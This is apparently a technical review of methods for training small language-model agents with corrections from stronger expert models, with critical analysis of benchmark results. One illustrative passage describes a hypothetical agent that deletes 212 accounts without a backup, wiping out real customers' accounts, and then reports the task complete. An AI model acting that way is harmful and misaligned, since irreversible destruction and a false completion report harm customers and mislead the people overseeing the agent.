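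Neither measurement tests whether the expert is right. High perplexity can mean that the expert's predictions are unreliable, but it can also mean that the student made a mistake and the expert correctly gave it a low probability. High entropy can mean that several good continuations exist. In a loop, the expert may assign each repeated word a high probability, so perplexity would be low even though the guidance is useless.

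### Acting and scoring

A more direct test is to let the expert act. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, Zhao and Yu (2026) did this in the same three multi-turn environments, with a 9-billion-parameter expert and a 4-billion-parameter student. In each run of the untrained student, they found the turn where its reasoning differed most from the expert's, restored the environment to that turn, and let the expert finish the task eight times. The table covers the 682 to 814 states per environment that came from turn five or later.

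| Environment | Student's success from these states | Expert's success per takeover | Lost states rescued at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 39.9% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| WebShop | 6.1% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 18.6% | 27.5% | 51.7% |

The expert could recover from many states in which the student had failed, but a single takeover beat the student by only four to nine points. The rescue column compares eight attempts by the expert with one by the student. The student might also have succeeded sometimes with eight attempts.

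Zhao and Yu then asked why the student still wasted turns after training on this expert's scores. After ordinary on-policy distillation, the student ran out of turns in about a third of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks and more than half of WebShop tasks. They attribute this to the expert scoring one token at a time, without information about how the run ends. One more look around the room is reasonable by itself, so it gets an acceptable score, even when a long series of such looks uses up the turn limit.

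To test this, they showed the expert one of its own successful takeovers and had it score the student's text again. The probability it gave to searching words, such as "check" and "look", fell by 6% to 17%, and to hedging words, such as "maybe", by 8% to 13%. The probability it gave to the rest of the student's reasoning fell by only 4% to 5%. They then fine-tuned the expert to score text as it did after seeing a takeover, but without being shown one, and used it for ordinary on-policy distillation. The student's success rate rose from 65.8% to 81.9% on ALFWorld, from 34.6% to 55.9% on WebShop and from 34.6% to 47.8% on ScienceWorld, and it ran out of turns about half as often.

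This is good evidence that an expert that can finish a task can still give scores that train the student to waste time. It also weakens the case for Guided-OPD. Across all 12 of Zhao and Yu's combinations of models and environments, Guided-OPD averaged 38.1% success, against 38.2% for ordinary on-policy distillation. The two studies used different prompts. In particular, Li, Zheng and colleagues showed the models only the last two steps of the history, whereas Zhao and Yu kept all of it.

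In mathematics, the expert's actions get worse too, so the difference between acting and scoring does not settle the whole dispute. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, had experts continue partial student solutions to competition problems. A 4-billion-parameter expert solved 61.0% of the problems from scratch, 28.9% when continuing from the first half of a student's solution, and 22.4% when continuing from the first 90%. A 7-billion-parameter expert fell only from 46.6% to 37.1% at the halfway point and hardly any further after that. Zhang and colleagues did not test the experts on their own partial solutions, so some of the drop may come from length or from having little room left to change course. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separated right from wrong student attempts and found a marked decline with length on the wrong ones, which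 agrees with the earlier result that experts often adopt a student's wrong answer.

An agent's environment may make recovery easier by exposing the student's mistakes. If the student is wrong about what is in a drawer, the expert can find out by opening it, whereas a false claim in a written proof gets no such check. How much of the student's reasoning the expert reads also matters. In simulated multi-turn retail customer service, *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) found that the expert's disagreement with the student faded within a turn as the expert read more of the student's text. This fading did not accumulate across turns because the models' chat format dropped the reasoning from earlier turns. Drift across turns began at the student's first error. This suggests that an uncorrected mistake affects the expert more than the amount of student text does, at least when the history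 leaves out earlier reasoning.

Developers can also train the expert for the job. Zhang and colleagues rewarded their 4-billion-parameter expert for reaching correct answers from partial student solutions. Its success rate when starting from the halfway point rose from 28.9% to 49.9%, but its success rate when solving problems from scratch fell by 6.6 points. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* that extra training on whole problems improved an expert's own solutions but did little to help it continue partial ones. A model's benchmark score is therefore a weak guide to how well it will work as an expert.

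### How a student can surpass its expert

A student can succeed more often than the expert it imitates, and several of these did. LEAP's ALFWorld student did so because the corrections it learned from drew on facts that GPT-4o lacked when it played alone. Over many games, the student also learned where the simulator tends to put things, while GPT-4o relied on general knowledge of households.

A student can also learn from an unreliable expert if only the successful runs are selected. An expert that finishes a task in one attempt out of eight still produces one good run, which is enough for the student to learn from. Zhao and Yu used the shortest takeover that passed their check, and their 4-billion-parameter student ended well above the expert's scores of 63.1% on ALFWorld, 33.5% on WebShop and 32.0% on ScienceWorld. The same procedure also worked when the small model was its own expert,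 with scores of 72.7%, 58.1% and 42.4% on the same benchmarks.

Students sometimes beat an expert mainly because the expert is handicapped. A 30-billion-parameter expert in Zhao and Yu's tests completed only 2.9% of WebShop tasks, because on most turns it replied without calling the shopping tool. Every student beat it, including the untrained ones. Whether a student beats its expert can also depend on the metric. The largest Guided-OPD student beat its expert on average score, which gives partial credit (42.6 against 41.4), but completed fewer tasks (25.4% against 27.7%).

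Without a verifier to tell good runs from bad ones, a developer can select takeovers by asking a model to judge each one or by keeping the outcome on which most of them agree. With a model as judge, Zhao and Yu's student reached 82.6% on ALFWorld, 55.9% on WebShop and 50.3% on ScienceWorld. Selecting by the true outcome gave 85.9%, 65.0% and 49.0%. The judge fell furthest short on WebShop, where a product can look right but miss one requirement. Voting did better there, at 63.1%. The vote on ALFWorld is weaker evidence because it counted only takeovers that ended within the turn limit. The environment ended runs early only on success, so this in effect limited the vote to successful takeovers.

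A vote or a judge can choose only among the expert's own actions. If all eight takeovers buy the wrong size, the vote will select the wrong size, and a judge that misreads the request in the same way will approve it. An expert can also hold back a student that has already surpassed it. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) tracked students during on-policy distillation and found that many overtook their expert and then fell back. On tasks that the expert never solved, success dropped from its peak by 27.4 points for a Qwen student and 22.1 for a Gemma student, while success on tasks that the expert always solved stayed near its peak. Continued training pulls the student toward the expert's choices even when its own are better, and without a measure of success the developer cannot tell an improvement from a mistake.

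### A pilot test

The best way to choose an expert is to try each candidate on the student's failures, since benchmark scores, perplexity and entropy are poor guides. This requires an environment that can restart from a saved state or replay the student's actions exactly.

1. Collect about 100 failed runs from tasks like those the agent will face. Pick one turn at random from each, leaving enough turns to finish.
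2. From each of these states, let every candidate finish the task once, with the same history, tools and remaining turns. Include the student as a candidate, because some failures are bad luck that a second attempt would fix.
3. Count the rescues with the verifier. If there is none, have a person judge the endings without knowing who produced them.
4. Subtract the student's rescue rate from each expert's.

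Repeated attempts from each state make the success rates more precise, but the developer should report the average success per attempt rather than the share of states rescued at least once. An expert with only a 7% chance of success from every state would rescue 44% of them at least once in eight attempts, close to the ALFWorld figure in the table above.

If a candidate rescues far more runs than the student does, its takeovers are worth collecting, but its token scores still need a separate trial. If no candidate succeeds, the developer can repeat the test and give the candidates hidden information. A high count is then weaker evidence, because an expert that knows where the kettle is will nearly always find it. For a privileged expert, the developer should also use the pilot to count how many corrections give a reason that the student could have found in its own history.

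## Collecting corrections by takeover or turn by turn

Once a developer has an expert that can rescue the student's runs, they must decide when the expert should act and which of its actions the student should train on. The expert can take over once and finish the task, or the two models can share a run turn by turn while the expert records what it would do in every state. Lauffer and colleagues tested takeover, and Li and colleagues mainly tested turn-by-turn sharing, both on software repair.

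### One takeover per run

Lauffer and colleagues call their takeovers *on-policy expert corrections*, because each one starts from a history the student has written. They build the training data like this:

1. Draw a random turn between 0 and 30, with every value equally likely.
2. Let the student work until that turn. If it submits a patch first, discard the run, which contains no expert actions.
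3. Rewrite the history in the expert's format. Models differ in their system prompts and in how they write tool calls, so the earlier calls need translating.
4. Let the expert act until it submits a patch or runs out of turns.
5. Run the unit tests and drop the run if any of them fails.
6. Drop the run if it contains the same action with the same arguments three times in a row, or 20 or more file-reading commands in a row.
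7. Translate the history into the student's format and train the student on the expert's turns only.

Step 7 uses *masking*. If the expert takes over at turn k of a run with T turns, the training loss is

L = − Σ log π_student(a_t | s_t), summed from t = k to T

where a_t is the expert's action and s_t is the history before it. The student's own turns remain in s_t, so the student reads its failed search while it learns what the expert did next. Those turns do not appear in the sum as actions, so training does not make the student more likely to repeat them. The loss leaves out the environment's replies as well.

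### The run with 29 lost turns

The published run in which the student searched for 29 turns concerns yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. A user had reported that the patterns telling it which files to ignore could not be given as a list. When the expert took over, the student had just viewed files 27 times in a row.

After two more file views, the expert wrote that the program accepted ignore patterns only as a block of text, both in the general settings and in the settings for individual rules. It wrote a script that reproduced both errors, then changed the code in both places and ran the script again. The errors were gone, but the script still listed a file in an ignored folder as "not ignored". The expert traced this to the script itself, which used full temporary paths where the patterns required relative ones.

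The settings for individual rules took longer. The expert revised its script several times and twice edited the function that decides which rules apply to a file before the output looked right. It then wrote a broader test, ran the project's own test suite, which passed, and submitted. All this took about 30 turns.

With masking, the student trains on those 30 turns and on none of its own. Ordinary expert recordings could not supply the turns just after the takeover, because these follow a long failed search. The first two actions the student learns to copy, though, are further file views. As the expert's work fills more of the history, the data starts to resemble a normal expert run. The expert's detours also stayed in the data because the tests passed.

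Step 6 should have removed this run under the published rule, since its 27 file views exceed the limit of 20. Yet Lauffer and colleagues present it as an example from their training data, so their filter may count commands differently than they describe.

### What the takeovers added

The main student had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also served as the expert. Lauffer and colleagues collected takeovers on 2,308 tasks that the student had not trained on. The combined runs passed the tests 62.3% of the time, versus 36% when the student worked alone on tasks from the same collection. They then trained the student further on different mixtures of data and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues where a patch is correct if it passes hidden tests.

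| Further training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrected runs included, without masking | 31.8% |
| Corrected runs included, without repetition filtering | 36.4% |

Replacing some expert runs with corrected ones improved results with about the same amount of data. The model trained on the even mixture of 1,922 runs solved 23 more tasks than the one trained on 2,000 expert runs, and the model trained on the larger mixture solved 20 more than the one trained on 3,000 expert runs. On 500 tasks, though, a difference of four percentage points has a margin of error of about six points if the two results are independent. The margin is smaller when both models attempt the same tasks, but not negligible.

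The way a benchmark is run can affect scores as much as the training does. SWE-smith-LM-32B, a rival model trained on about 5,000 expert runs, scored 40.2% in its developers' report but 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues ran it on their own setup. The corrected student has no lead over the published score. The rerun is the fairer comparison because it uses the same setup, and its result is close to the 36.0% in the table, which came from a student that had also seen 5,000 expert runs in total. The total for the best mixture was similar, at 4,961. Still, a developer who compares scores across papers can expect unexplained differences as large as the effect of the corrections.

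Masking made the largest difference. Without it, the student gained only 0.6 points, so training on its own turns canceled nearly all the benefit of training on the expert's turns. This fits a separate result in which training the 32-billion-parameter student on its own successful runs made it much worse. GPT-5's classification of the failures also supports this. It attributed 41% of the original student's wrong patches to a failure to follow instructions, compared with 24% for the best mixture and 47% for the student trained without masking.

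The effect of repetition filtering is harder to explain. The filter removed only 45 runs, or 3.6%, yet leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. Masking already excludes the student's loops from the loss, so the harm must come from the expert's turns or from chance. An expert that takes over during a loop may sometimes continue it, as Claude briefly did with the yamllint files, and the student then learns to prolong loops. A run with a long loop can still pass the tests if the task is easy enough.

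A second student with 7 billion parameters learned from an expert with 32 billion. It trained on corrected runs plus 1,000 expert runs by Claude. The table shows its results on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task benchmark.

| 7-billion-parameter student | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Before correction | 13.3% |
| After correction | 17% |
| Without masking | 17% |
| Without repetition filtering | 11% |

Masking made no difference for the student with 7 billion parameters but was essential for the one with 32 billion, so there is little reason to leave it out. Filtering mattered more for the smaller student than for the larger one. Both models in the smaller student's experiment were prone to loops, and the filter removed 8.5% of the runs. The corrected student solved 20.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a relative improvement of 14% over behavior cloning.

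Lauffer and colleagues also tested whether early or late takeovers teach more. They formed three sets of 372 corrected runs, grouped by when the expert took over, and added 372 expert runs to each. The student solved 31.2% of tasks before this training. After training, it solved 31% with the set of takeovers at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% with the set for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% with the set for turns 16 to 30. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that later takeovers help more, but the experiment leaves the question open. The largest difference is eight tasks out of 500, and the late takeovers came from tasks that the student had not finished by then, so the three sets differ in their tasks as well as their timing.

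The corrections also did not reduce loops more than ordinary expert runs did. The published percentages imply that about 40 failed runs ended in a loop before the extra training, compared with 28 after training on 3,000 expert runs and 29 after training on the best mixture. The corrected student's advantage came mostly from better patches. This is a little surprising for a method meant to teach recovery from situations like the yamllint search, although GPT-5's classifications are only a rough guide.

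### A choice at every turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to DAgger. Each round of their main method, *turn mixing*, works as follows:

1. Set β, the probability that the expert acts. It is 1 in the first round.
2. Start a run on each of 512 tasks.
3. At every turn, give the history to the expert and save its proposed action as the label for that state.
4. With probability β, carry out the expert's action. Otherwise let the student choose an action and carry out that one.
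5. Add the executed action and its result to the history, and return to step 3 until the run ends.
6. Drop runs that did not submit a valid patch. Train the student on the expert's label for every turn of the others, including turns on which the student acted.
7. Lower β and start the next round with the updated student.

The method is meant to reduce β toward zero, but in the experiments it went from 1.0 to 0.8 and then stayed at 0.6 for the last three of five rounds. The expert therefore took about 72% of all turns. At β = 0.6, the chance that the student acts on the next five turns in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Because the student usually gets only one or two turns at a time, the data can contain short mistakes, such as opening the wrong file, but is unlikely to contain long ones, such as spending 29 turns looking for a bug.

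A variant lets the student act for a random number of turns, up to 40, before the expert finishes the run. It resembles the takeovers described above, except that the expert also labels the student's turns, and the student trains on those labels too. Li and colleagues gave more weight to long opening stretches by the student as training went on.

The two student models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was a coding model with 30 billion. All the methods in the table used the same tools. The figures are success rates on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that could run on the researchers' system.

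| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behavior cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Expert completion | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn mixing came first at both sizes, ahead of on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points. To see how much of this could be chance, take the standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks:

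SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is 2.06 points for 27.3% on 466 tasks and 1.96 points for 23.4%. If the two results were independent, the 95% margin for their difference would be 1.96 × √(2.06² + 1.96²), or about 5.6 points, and about 5.8 for the larger student. Both observed differences are smaller than these margins.

That calculation is too pessimistic, because both students attempted the same tasks. At the smaller size, turn mixing solved about 127 of them and distillation about 109. Whether this difference of 18 is significant depends on how many tasks only one of the two solved. It would be significant at the usual 5% level if there were 84 such tasks or fewer, but two unrelated models with these success rates would have about 176. The published totals do not show which figure is closer to the actual count. The methods rank in the same order at both sizes, which gives the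 result some support, but the two comparisons share an expert and a set of tasks, and neither margin includes the variation between training runs.

Expert completion scored 1.1 points higher than on-policy distillation at each size, a difference of about five tasks, which is too small to distinguish the two methods. It scored 2.8 and 2.5 points lower than turn mixing, and these differences are also well within the margins of error.

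The comparison with behavior cloning looks stronger, especially the 6.4-point difference for the larger student, but the training sets were unequal. For behavior cloning, Li and colleagues ran the expert once on each task and kept only the 684 runs that passed the tests. The other expert-based methods started from five rounds of 512 runs and required only a valid submission. Some of the advantage may come from having more data or from keeping the expert's unsuccessful attempts.

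The reinforcement learning results need even more caution. Reinforcement learning used 293 tasks of moderate difficulty, while the expert-based methods had 2,338 available. The student attempted each task eight times in each of three passes, so it practiced a lot on a narrow set. Gains of half a point are poor for that setup, but they don't show that reinforcement learning would do as badly with the full set of tasks.

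Training with an expert mostly changed whether the student submitted a patch by the end of a run. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter student did so in 52.1% of its runs. Every method that used the expert raised this to at least 97%, while reinforcement learning left it at 53.4%. Complete expert runs, without corrections, can clearly teach a student to finish and submit.

The differences between the expert-based methods are smaller. Claude Opus 4.7 assigned a main cause to each failure, and the table shows the share of failed submitted patches attributed to each of two causes.

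| Training, 4B student | Syntax or runtime error | Wrong file |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 21.1% |
| Behavior cloning | 20.3% | 23.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 17.6% | 19.1% |
| Expert completion | 17.9% | 15.7% |
| Turn mixing | 15.9% | 19.7% |

Turn mixing produced fewer broken patches than behavior cloning. Expert completion had the fewest edits to the wrong file, and Li and colleagues suggest that longer stretches of expert work teach the student to navigate a codebase. That is plausible, but the four-point difference from turn mixing could easily be chance. They also report that turn mixing led to fewer loops than distillation in runs without a submission. Only about 10 runs per model ended without a submission, and the published shares do not correspond to whole numbers of runs, so these shares are best ignored.

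### Tested actions and untried labels

Suppose a repair takes 40 turns and the expert takes over at turn 16. The student gets 25 expert actions to learn from, all of which were executed. If the tests pass, the developer knows that these actions together led to a working patch. With turn mixing at β = 0.6, the student gets 40 expert labels from a run of the same length, but on about 16 turns the environment executes the student's action instead, so the tests don't check the expert's suggestions for those turns.

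In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer gives this as a reason to prefer takeovers to single-turn labels. He adds that an expert who labels each turn separately must reprocess the history each time, while an expert who takes over processes it once. Developers can save some of that work by packing turns with a shared history into one training sequence, as Li and colleagues do.

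It is less clear how much the tests improve the training data. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) found no clear gain in accuracy from training on only the successful takeovers instead of all completed ones, either on questions that require searching Wikipedia or on household tasks. An unsuccessful run can still contain many good actions. Lauffer and colleagues did not train on failed runs for comparison, so it is unknown how much their test filter contributed.

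Filtering by tests also changes which situations the student sees. It removes runs in which the student did damage the expert could not repair, as well as tasks that were too hard for the expert. On a second, harder group of 2,476 tasks, only 12% of the takeovers passed, and those probably came from the easier tasks. Turn mixing with a check for valid submission is at least a workable alternative for a developer with no verifier.

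### Which mistakes the data covers

A takeover can follow a long series of the student's own mistakes, but only the expert's first action has a history with no earlier expert turns, because after that the expert has begun to repair the damage. Turn mixing yields a label at every turn, including those on which the student acts, but the expert's frequent turns keep the run from going far wrong. Lauffer and colleagues never started a takeover after turn 30, although some repairs took up to 80 turns, so their data probably contain few of the mistakes that students tend to make late in a run, such as misreading the output of a final test.

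Neither experiment isolates the effect of using the student's histories, because the methods also differ in filtering, amount of data or choice of tasks. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*. The expert was a frozen copy of the student from before training, given written advice for each type of task. One student learned to predict the expert's next action from histories in the expert's runs, and another learned to do so from histories in its own runs. Both got the same number of examples per task, and the researchers replaced the student's runs with fresh ones after each of eight rounds.

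They repeated this with three models in four environments. Learning from the student's own histories gave the higher success rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons, by about 2 points on average. On WebShop, for example, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 73.3% instead of 70.2%, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.7. These errors were calculated from one trained model's repeated attempts at the test tasks, so they too leave out the variation between training runs. In the two exceptions, both on questions that require data-lookup tools, learning from the student's histories scored 0.6 points lower.

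The advantage is real but modest, perhaps because the expert's runs already contained some mistakes, though far fewer than the student's. About 83% to 85% of the examples from student runs contained an uncorrected error, compared with 14% to 19% of those from expert runs. When Gao and colleagues restarted several trained students from the same faulty histories, the student trained on its own histories corrected the most errors and completed the most tasks. This is direct evidence of the recovery that both software methods try to teach, and the student learned it from expert labels that were never carried out in the environment.

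The same study shows that the expert should write the whole turn. For one model, the share of appropriate actions fell from 80.2% to 56.2% when the expert had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of its tool call. An expert who starts in the middle of a bad action has little room to choose a better one.

### Guarantees and outdated histories

DAgger's guarantee covers neither software method. Its proof requires β to shrink toward zero and the student to retrain on the data from all rounds, but Li and colleagues stopped lowering β at 0.6 and trained on each new batch in turn. In a takeover, only the expert's first action labels a state that the student reached alone, and Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they lose the guarantee. The theorem guarantees little for neural networks anyway, so losing it matters less than whether the training states resemble the ones the student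 encounters later.

The student's partial runs may stop resembling its current behavior during training. Lauffer and colleagues collected these runs before training on the corrections, so every update made them a little less typical of the current student. If the student learns early on not to page through files in small blocks, further corrections for that habit have little value, and its new mistakes go uncorrected. Lauffer and colleagues suggest collecting takeovers in several rounds or continuously. Li and colleagues' method already does this by starting new runs with the updated student in each round.

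*Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* compares takeovers collected once, from the original student, with takeovers collected throughout training from the current student. In both sets, the researchers kept only correct solutions and masked the student's part. Takeovers from the current student led to higher accuracy and less damage to the student's general abilities. But the problems were single-turn reasoning puzzles without tools, so the result may not carry over to long software tasks.

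The paper also includes a multi-turn test in ScienceWorld, which compared a student trained on fresh takeovers by GPT-5.4-mini with one trained on a fixed set of the same expert's runs. The takeover student was behind for the first two passes through the tasks and 13% ahead after five. The test does not isolate the effect of outdated histories, because the fixed set contained no student turns and because the takeover student received new expert text in every pass, while the expert produced the fixed set only once.

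Small delays in refreshing the data seem to do little harm. On the puzzles, letting the student's openings lag behind the current model by up to three updates cut training time by 23.8% and lowered accuracy only slightly. A developer therefore doesn't need to refresh the data after every update, but should probably do so when the student's behavior has visibly changed.

DAgger keeps all the older corrections, but there is some evidence against doing so. *LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write and repair programs that test chip designs. In the first stage, the expert wrote both the drafts and the repairs. In the second, the expert repaired the current student's drafts, and in the third, the student repaired its own. The student's success rate rose from 28.4% to 60.2%, 67.0% and 69.2% over the three stages, passing its expert's 63.9%.

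Training on the stages in sequence worked better than training once on all the data together. The researchers think this is because pooling dilutes the corrections most relevant to the current student. Their task is well suited to discarding old data because each new program replaces the previous one and the model sees only the latest version. Dropping old examples of early turns is riskier for a software agent, which still has to get through those turns before its newer mistakes become relevant.

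### Adding full expert runs

Full expert runs are one way to cover the early turns. When the expert takes over at a random turn up to 30, most corrected runs show how to continue a task but not how to begin one. Step 7 masks the student's turns before the takeover, even if they were good. A student trained only on these runs would get few examples of a good first search.

In early tests, Lauffer and colleagues found that a mixture of corrected runs and full expert runs did better than either alone, and they used a mixture at both model sizes. The best proportion is uncertain. Increasing the number of expert runs from 961 to 2,000, while keeping the same 961 corrected runs, raised the score by only one point, or five tasks.

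Gao and colleagues tested the proportions more systematically. They varied whether the expert or the student wrote the history and which of them began the current action. With a 14-billion-parameter model, an equal mixture of the four combinations scored 0.5 to 3.3 points higher than the best single combination. Increasing the share of the two combinations in which one model wrote the history and the other began the action improved the results further. But removing examples written wholly by the expert or wholly by the student made the results worse than with the equal mixture.

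The order of the examples also affected how quickly the student improved. Experiments in three environments moved most of the expert-only examples into the first four of the eight rounds without changing the total. Halfway through training, the student was 8.7 to 13.2 points ahead of one that received the same mixture in every round. By the end, the lead was only 0.7 to 2.0 points. Starting with expert runs therefore mainly saves time, but it also means the first corrections go to a student that can already do the basics of the task.

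## Choosing which mistakes to correct

In turn mixing, the expert labels every turn, while the takeovers that Lauffer and colleagues collected began at a random turn. Neither method chooses turns based on the student's mistakes, so much of the expert's work goes to turns that were fine or to mistakes the student would soon have fixed. A developer who can pay for only a few corrections per run needs a way to find the turns where a correction would change the result.

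### A detour and a deletion

Suppose an agent has to remove the test accounts from a company's customer database, and its run goes like this:

| Turn | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the tables | Finds the accounts table |
| 2 | Opens the billing manual | Nothing relevant |
| 3 | Goes back to the accounts table | Sees the column of email addresses |
| 4 | Searches for addresses containing "test" | 212 matches |
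| 5 | Deletes all 212 accounts, with no backup | "212 rows deleted" |
| 6 | Reports that the task is complete | Run ends |

Some of those accounts belonged to real customers, including one whose address began with "contest".

The first visible error is the billing manual. It used up a turn, and the agent dropped it without being told, an example of *self-recovery*. The deletion is the error that decided the outcome, because nothing the agent did afterward could have brought the customers back. The search on turn 4 was too broad, but it did no damage by itself, and the agent could still have read through the list before deleting anything.

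The detour is also much easier to spot than the deletion, because the manual was plainly irrelevant, while the database returned a success message for the deletion. An expert who corrected only turn 2 would have saved one turn but not prevented the loss of the customers.

### SCoRe: correcting the earliest error

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, propose a method called SCoRe, which spends corrections only on failed runs. Their expert was a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters. The tasks were mathematics with a code interpreter and questions that require web search. After some behavior cloning, the method works as follows:

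1. The student attempts a new task and finishes it alone.
2. The expert reads the whole run together with the correct answer. If the student's answer is wrong, the expert names the earliest turn that went wrong and explains why.
3. The expert rewrites that one turn, and the student continues from there.
4. If the student goes wrong again, the expert corrects the new error in the same way, up to a limit of five attempts.
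5. If the student reaches the right answer, the corrected run joins the training data.

In one geometry problem, a triangle had two equal angles of 22.5 degrees. The student calculated the third angle, 135 degrees, but recorded it as one of the equal ones. The expert replaced that turn, and the student found the answer without further help. Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction.

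A later phase of reinforcement learning also uses the location of the error, starting the student from the turn where it went wrong instead of from the beginning. The student earns the main reward for a correct final answer. If the answer is wrong, it still gets 0.5 for reproducing the expert's correction, or 0.1 for a well-formed action that differs from the original error. The table gives average scores out of 100.

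| Training | Eight reasoning benchmarks, 7B student | Four web-search benchmarks, 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| Behavior cloning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 22.2 |
| SCoRe corrections only | 46.1 | 25.4 |
| SCoRe corrections, then reinforcement learning | 52.3 | 30.5 |
| The 72B expert itself | 51.1 | 27.3 |

The corrections alone added about three points to behavior cloning on the same number of tasks, and reinforcement learning added more. Having the student practice from the beginning of each task instead of from its error lowered the reasoning score from 52.3 to 48.4. Knowing where the student went wrong therefore seems at least as useful for choosing practice states as for supplying a better action to copy.

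Lyu and colleagues give two reasons not to follow DAgger in correcting every turn. First, many actions can be judged right or wrong only later, when a tool returns its result or the task ends, but an expert who labels each turn as it happens has to judge them before then. Second, the expert makes mistakes, and DAgger trains on all of the expert's labels, whereas SCoRe keeps a correction only if the student went on to succeed.

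The point about timing is a good reason to read the finished run, but not to correct only one turn. The expert in LEAP also reads finished runs and may correct several turns in each. As for unreliable labels, turn mixing outperformed behavior cloning even though it trained on many labels that nobody had tested. Lyu and colleagues tried a denser alternative to SCoRe, in which the expert judged every turn and the student's reward was the share of turns judged helpful. It scored 25.5 on the web-search benchmarks, against 30.5 for SCoRe, but the two methods differ in more than the number of turns judged.

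The success filter can also keep corrections that were unnecessary or poorly reasoned. A student that succeeds after a correction might have succeeded on a second try without one, and SCoRe doesn't include such a try for comparison. A correct answer also doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. In one published example, the question is which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" earned. The student named an Ivor Novello Award, which members of Deep Purple had indeed won, but the reference answer was the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. The expert, which had seen that answer, wrote that the Hall of Fame induction was the band's most significant award. The student finished from there and the run passed. As with the kettle on the stove, the correction depends on information the student could not have known.

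Lyu and colleagues also derive a bound in which the extra cost grows as εT, without the factor u from DAgger's guarantee. Their proof assumes that a turn on which the student agrees with the expert costs no more than a turn in the expert's own run. This is false after the deletion, because the customers are still gone even if the student does exactly what the expert would do on turn 6. The bound is therefore reasonable for mistakes that are easy to repair, but not for irreversible ones.

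### PivotOPD: finding the turn that decided the outcome

He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTOPD*, define a decisive error precisely. Let L(s) be the smallest number of turns in which anyone could complete the task from state s, with L(s) infinite if the task has become impossible. An action is a *pivotal mistake* if

L(s_{t+1}) > L(s_t)

so that the task is farther from completion after the action than before it. In the database run, three turns remain after turn 1: a correct search, a deletion and a report. Three still remain after the agent opens the manual, and three after the overly broad search. The deletion makes L infinite, so it is the only pivotal mistake in the run.

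Calculating L requires a program that knows the full state of the environment. ALFWorld has one, and He and colleagues used it to examine 420 runs by three Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters. Of the 262 failed runs, 59% contained a pivotal mistake, such as picking up the wrong object. The first such mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12 of a possible 30. In the other 41%, the agent never moved farther from the goal but didn't reach it in time, so there was no pivotal mistake to correct.

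The researchers then replayed the 72 failed runs in which the 8-billion-parameter model had made a pivotal mistake, changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the run | Success after replay |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| The model tries the pivotal turn again | 6.9% |
| Correct action at a later turn | 17.2% |
| Correct action at the pivotal turn | 59.0% |
| Mistake kept, correct actions on the next two turns | 58.3% |

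This is the best evidence that the position of a correction matters. The program chooses actions using knowledge that the agent lacks, such as where an object is, which probably inflates the success rates. But a correction at a later turn used the same knowledge and helped far less. According to the last row, an expert who steps in just after the mistake can help about as much as one who prevents it, which is encouraging for anyone who collects corrections.

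Most environments have no program that calculates L, so in training a stronger model, the expert, reads each finished run and its outcome. It picks up to five turns where the student may have gone wrong and names a better action for each. A turn counts as pivotal if the student's action differed from the expert's. In ALFWorld, at least one chosen turn was within one turn of the true first pivotal mistake in 71% of failed runs with a 30-billion-parameter expert, and in 84% with a 122-billion-parameter one. Picking the same number of turns at random gave 34% and 28%. The expert clearly does better than chance, although the test is fairly lenient because it allows several guesses and counts near misses.

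Training then has two parts, along with ordinary reinforcement learning:

- For *prevention*, the researchers give a frozen copy of the student a hint that names the better action, and calculate how the hint changes the probability of each token in the student's original response. The student trains toward the tokens that the hint makes more likely and away from those it makes less likely.
- For *recovery*, the mistake stays in the history. The expert names the best next action from the resulting state, and the hinted copy writes a full turn that leads to it. The student learns to write that turn without the hint. In ALFWorld this continues for two turns, the second of which requires a replayed copy of the environment.

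The recovery part addresses a weakness of methods that learn only from the student's own actions. After ordinary on-policy distillation, the student still gave the correct action a probability below 1% at every pivotal turn. Eight attempts would include the correct action at most 8% of the time, so there were almost no correct actions to reinforce.

A student with 1.7 billion parameters reached 73.7% on ALFWorld with this method, compared with 68.2% for the best of 13 other methods. Placing the same hints at random turns gave 62.6%, which again suggests that location matters. Prevention without recovery reached 72.5%, so the recovery turns added little to overall success, but they made a large difference once a mistake had happened. When He and colleagues started 8-billion-parameter students just after each of the 72 pivotal mistakes, the untrained model recovered 8.3% of the time. The rate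 was 20.3% after ordinary on-policy distillation, 45.8% after prevention alone and 72.7% after the full method.

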